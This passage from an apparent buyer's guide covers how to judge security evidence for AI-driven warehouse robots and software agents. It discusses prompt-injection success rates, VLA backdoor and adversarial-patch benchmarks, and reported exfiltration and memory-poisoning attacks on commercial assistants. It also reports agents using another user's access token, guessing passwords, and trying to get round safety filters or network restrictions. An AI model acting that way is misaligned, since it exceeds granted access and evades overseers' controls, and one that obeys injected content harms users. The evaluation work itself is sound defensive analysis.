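| Warehouse | National workplace-safety authority | Injuries that national law makes reportable |
| Warehouse | Data protection authority | A leak of personal data that puts people at risk |
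| Robot maker or software vendor | National cybersecurity response team and the EU agency ENISA | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority | A serious incident, once the high-risk rules apply |

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected products, has imposed a duty to report exploited flaws since September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It is less clear whether a printed label that misleads a planner counts as such a flaw. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't yet cover machinery, and the Commission has until August 2028 to extend it. The warehouse should therefore write a reporting duty into its contracts, with a deadline for the vendor to warn its customers and a named contact on each side.

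## Judging whether the evidence is good enough

Any vendor trying to sell the warehouse a robot will have a security test to show, and the headline figure will probably look good. The buyer has to find out what that figure covers. Such percentages, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's injection tests, are the share of test attempts that succeeded, not the chance of a breach at a customer.

### What a report must state

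A buyer can't interpret a success rate without knowing six things about the test.

| What the report must state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attacker's access | An attack that needs the weights threatens fewer buyers than one that needs a printer |
| The number of attempts | More attempts give a higher rate for the same system |
| Whether the attacker adapted to the defence | A defence may stop old attacks and fail against new ones |
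| Performance on normal tasks | A robot that does nothing is hard to misuse |
| The harm reached | A model can write a bad plan that nothing carries out, or refuse and act anyway |
| Simulation or real equipment | Simulators simplify lighting, movement, delays and emergency stops |

Evaluations can easily leave out performance on normal tasks, but measuring it can reverse their conclusions. In *AttackVLA*, adding a protective sentence to every instruction cut a backdoor's success rate from 75% to zero, but the robot then completed none of its normal tasks.

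To measure harm, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how often the attacker's goal gets into the robot's plan and how often it is achieved. Suppose an attack changes the plan in 60 of 100 runs, but the pallet reaches the wrong dock in only 20. The buyer needs to know what happened in the 40 runs where the plan changed but the pallet didn't reach the wrong dock. If a guard stopped the robot, the defence worked. If the robot dropped the pallet on the way, a more capable version of the same robot would be easier to exploit.

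Reports on defences should also state how often the defence wrongly stops the system, how much delay it adds, and whether the checker shares weaknesses with the model it checks. Liu and colleagues warn that the same attack may work on both a planner and a judge if they come from the same model family.

Developers differ a lot in what they disclose. When VentureBeat compared their reports on prompt injection in 2026, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, and another developer had claimed better resistance without giving a figure. OpenAI has since published results for repeated attempts.

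### How much a zero proves

In Anthropic's browser test, attackers beat Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards on in none of 129 scenarios. Let p be the true share of such scenarios that these attackers could beat. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹²⁹. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer here.

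The 2.3% figure refers to scenarios that attackers can beat within ten attempts, the number Anthropic allowed per scenario. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but 2.3% is safer because ten attempts on the same web page are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

The limit also applies only to attackers no stronger than those in the test. In an earlier test on graphical interfaces, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on succeeded 0% of the time, which was probably accurate for the attacker used, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger automated attacker. Against the same model without extra safeguards, the new attacker succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts, and at least once in 78.6% of scenarios when it had 200 attempts.

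### How much repeated attempts add

For the next model, Opus 4.6, the stronger attacker's single-attempt rate was 17.8%. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰,

which differs from 100% by about one part in 100 million billion. Twenty attempts would already have given 98%. The measured figure for 200 attempts was 78.6%, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later version of this test.

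The attempts were therefore not independent. Attempts succeeded easily in some scenarios, while all 200 failed in about three others. Even those three may not be safe, because 200 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

### An attacker who chooses the weakest case

Both calculations treat the attacker's choice of scenario as random. A real attacker can buy the same product, find out which jobs it handles badly and attack only those.

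An average attack success rate can be much lower than the rate in the worst scenario, as it was in Opus 5's results on graphical interfaces. Without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of these successes were in one scenario, where the attacker had 200 attempts, so the rate there was 7.5%. Over 20 independent attempts, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once at the average rate, and a 79% chance at the rate in that scenario.

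The 2.3% limit has the same problem. If an office agent does 500 kinds of job, 2.3% of them is about 11, and an attacker needs only one. The 129 scenarios also aren't a random sample of any customer's work, because Anthropic's staff chose them. Christodorescu and colleagues note more generally that a check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% that attackers can search for systematically.

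A vendor should therefore report results for each scenario, including the worst. The worst of many results will look bad partly by chance, so testers should make new attack attempts in that scenario before judging how weak the system is there.

### A common test for attacks on VLAs

Most early attacks on VLAs had been tested only on OpenVLA and only in simulation, and each team used its own setup. *AttackVLA* tested nine attack methods, including one of its own, under the same conditions. It covered three open models and four groups of ten simulated tasks, then repeated three of the attacks on a real Franka arm. The backdoor attacks poisoned 4% of the training data. The table gives average success rates for five of the methods.

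| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST | π0-FAST on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| Altered image that freezes the arm | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% | Not tested |
| Extra text in the instruction | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% | Not tested |
| Backdoor that opens the gripper | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, the team's own | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 50.0% |

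OpenVLA was the easiest target for every attack in the table, so a result from OpenVLA alone is weak evidence about other models. The team thinks this is partly because OpenVLA uses a simple method to divide movements into bins, but the three models also differ in other ways.

Success also means different things in different rows. The patch attack counts as successful whenever the robot fails its task, while BackdoorVLA succeeds only if the robot carries out the attacker's whole sequence of movements. BackdoorVLA's 50.0% success rate on the real arm is therefore arguably the more worrying result.

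Counting every failure as a success for the attacker also inflates the attack's score, as it did in Guo and colleagues' tests. Without the trigger, the SpatialVLA model backdoored with BackdoorVLA completed only 19% of the hardest group of tasks, so an attack that did nothing would have scored 81% by that measure. On the real arm, the backdoored policy failed 40% of its normal tasks. If the clean policy was about as unreliable, the patch's 42.5% would be very weak evidence that the patch worked. *AttackVLA* acknowledges the general problem and calls for better measures.

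The benchmark covers altered inputs and planted behaviour in the VLA itself. It leaves out false memories, forged stock records, and the planner above the VLA, all of which matter to the warehouse. The team tried several defences but did not redesign its attack to get past them. The tests don't show whether a runtime guard would have stopped a dangerous movement.

### What simulation misses

*AttackVLA* reports that its attacks did worse on the real robot than in simulation, but only one of the three did worse when compared with the same model's simulated results. The backdoor that opens the gripper fell from 94.0% to 20.0%, BackdoorVLA hardly changed, and the patch did better. The comparison is rough because there were only a few real tasks and they differed from the simulated ones. Still, a buyer can't estimate how well an attack will work on a real robot by taking a fixed percentage off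 its simulated result.

Liu and colleagues recommend testing attacks at three levels. Simulators come first because they allow thousands of repeatable runs. Testers then check whether an attack still works through real cameras and sensors, and finally they run it on a working robot. The robot tests need a cage, low speed and force, soft targets, and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the model.

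The middle level takes little effort and is often worthwhile. A team can print a patch, photograph it from the heights and angles of the warehouse's cameras, and feed the pictures to the model without moving a robot. But this can't show whether the robot would recover after a wrong movement, so it doesn't replace the last level.

### A test platform for software agents

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, in 14 domains such as finance, travel and medicine. The simulated services offer agents the same tools as the real ones, and testers can reset them after each run. The benchmark has 2,806 normal tasks, 1,998 attacks through outside content, tools or skills, and 1,878 attacks by the user. A program checks the final state of the simulated service, for example whether money moved.

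An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to compromise an agent running GPT-5.1. The team then replayed the best attacks unchanged on eight other combinations of model and framework (the software that connects a model to its tools). Six of those combinations are shown below.

| Framework and model | Normal tasks completed | Indirect attacks | Attacks by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
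| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

The paper's text calls Claude Code the most robust agent, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against indirect attacks. In customer-relations tasks, indirect attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 9.3% of the time, but the agent completed just 4.2% of its ordinary tasks, so the low attack success rate may not show that it is resistant.

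GPT-5.2 was much harder to attack in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's framework. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OpenClaw's design. They may be right, but they developed the attacks against an agent in OpenAI's framework, so the attacks may be better suited to that framework. Either way, a buyer needs results for the complete product, because the same model can give quite different results in different software.

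Checking the final state also caught a failure that reading replies would miss. Agents in the OpenAI and Google frameworks often carried out a harmful action before refusing. The team suspects these frameworks send several tool calls at once, which leaves the model little chance to consider each one.

Here too, results vary widely around the average. Indirect attacks on Google's agent succeeded 13.9% of the time in Windows tasks and 84.2% in travel tasks. Across all tasks, the rate was 83.3% for attacks through skills and 26.7% for attacks through ordinary content such as emails. A company that doesn't install outside skills should therefore give more weight to the 26.7% figure.

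DTap leaves out robots, live services and attackers who adapt to each agent. An adaptive attacker would do better than a replay of fixed attacks, but a typical hostile email would probably do worse, because the team selected high-quality attacks. The results also predate the newest models. Building the platform took about 16,000 hours of expert work, far more than most buyers could manage, but anyone can use it to test a newer agent.

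### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have attacked people who use software agents. The clearest case is the ClawHub campaign, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets through malicious skills.

Researchers' demonstrations on commercial products are a different kind of evidence. Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven under the heading of real attacks. In one, a hidden instruction in a message made Microsoft 365 Copilot find private emails and put their contents in an innocent-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. In another, text planted in a document or website entered the long-term memory of the ChatGPT Mac app, which then kept sending the user's conversations to an outside server.

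These attacks worked on products people could buy, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation. They show what an attacker could do, but not that anyone lost data. The attack on Cursor, a code editor, worked only if the developer had turned off the confirmation step or chosen a mode that mostly skips it.

Agents also cause trouble without an attacker. During Anthropic's internal trials of Opus 4.6, an agent that wasn't logged in to a code-hosting site found another user's access token and used it. An early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. Less than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs that Anthropic monitored internally included attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, but an agent producing 1,000 outputs a day could still make one about every ten days.

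Unless the log also records what the agent had read, investigators can't tell such an accident from an attack.

The public evidence on robots is mostly demonstrations, such as the jailbreak of the Unitree robot dog. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a criminal attacking a working robot through its decision model.

### Whether few reports mean few attacks

There may really have been few attacks on robots. Not many robots run decision models yet, and most of those that do are in pilot projects with staff nearby. A thief can usually make more money by stealing passwords than by confusing a warehouse robot arm.

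But a company could easily miss an attack. When an adversarial patch makes a robot drop a box, it looks like an ordinary failure. A company that does find out may prefer to keep quiet.

The shortcut for zero results shows how much detection matters. If N robots run for a year with no recognised attack, and staff would recognise a share d of attacks, the 95% upper limit is about

3 / (N × d) attacks per robot per year.

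With ten robots and perfect detection, the limit is 0.3 attacks per robot per year. If staff recognise only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 3 per robot, or 30 a year across the warehouse. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the warehouse has measured its detection rate. It can do this by staging harmless attacks without telling the shift staff.

Even if every attack were detected, the field record would cover only the past, and attackers will have more to gain as more companies use these robots for valuable goods. Li and colleagues add that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do. Neither the field record nor the laboratory tests should therefore reassure a buyer much on their own.

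### Acceptance criteria for the warehouse

The evidence the warehouse needs depends on what a successful attack could do. The thresholds below are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Worst plausible harm | Example | Required before use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can put it right | A box goes to the wrong shelf | No success in 60 varied attack scenarios, so the rate is probably below 5% |
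| Serious loss | A pallet of phones leaves the site, or all ten robots stop for a shift | No success in 300 varied scenarios, so the rate is probably below 1%; attackers know the defences and can retry |
| Injury | A robot hits a person | Independent guards keep people safe whatever the model outputs |

If staff can fix the harm, most of the tests can run in simulation, with some on the warehouse's own robots. If a hostile label turned up once a week and worked 5% of the time, staff would have to move two or three boxes a year. Further testing would cost more than it saved.

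The tests for serious loss should use the real robots with every safeguard on. Three hundred tests of five minutes each take 25 hours, which is affordable, though designing 300 different scenarios takes much longer. Suppose attackers try to divert a $50,000 pallet 20 times a year. At a success rate of 1%, the expected loss is

20 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $10,000 a year.

If a barcode check at the dock costs less than that and would stop most of the losses, the warehouse should probably buy it no matter how well the model scores.

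One success in the 300 tests raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, so the robot has not met the criterion. The vendor can fix the fault, but the testers then need new scenarios. Otherwise the vendor could keep making small changes until the robot passed by luck. A system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one set of 300 tests, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent sets.

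Testing the model can't provide enough evidence about injuries. Showing with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one dangerous movement per million hours would take about three million hours of testing without a dangerous movement. Ten robots running day and night would need 34 years. The testers should instead assume that an attacker controls the model completely. They should send the guard the worst commands they can devise, with a dummy in the aisle, and check that the robot always stops in time. They should also check that the robot stops when they cut the guard's power or block its sensors. If even one dangerous command gets past the guard, the robot should not work near people until the vendor has fixed the guard and the testers have repeated all the tests.

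At every level, the robot must also do its ordinary work with the safeguards on. The warehouse might allow each robot one false stop per shift. If there are many more, staff will look for ways to switch the safeguards off.

A pass covers only the system the testers examined. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a system needs a new assessment when its trusted parts change, or when the way other parts reach them changes. The acceptance record should therefore list the versions of the planner, the VLA and the guard, along with the permitted jobs and areas. It should also give a date by which the warehouse will test again even if the system hasn't changed, because attackers will have improved.
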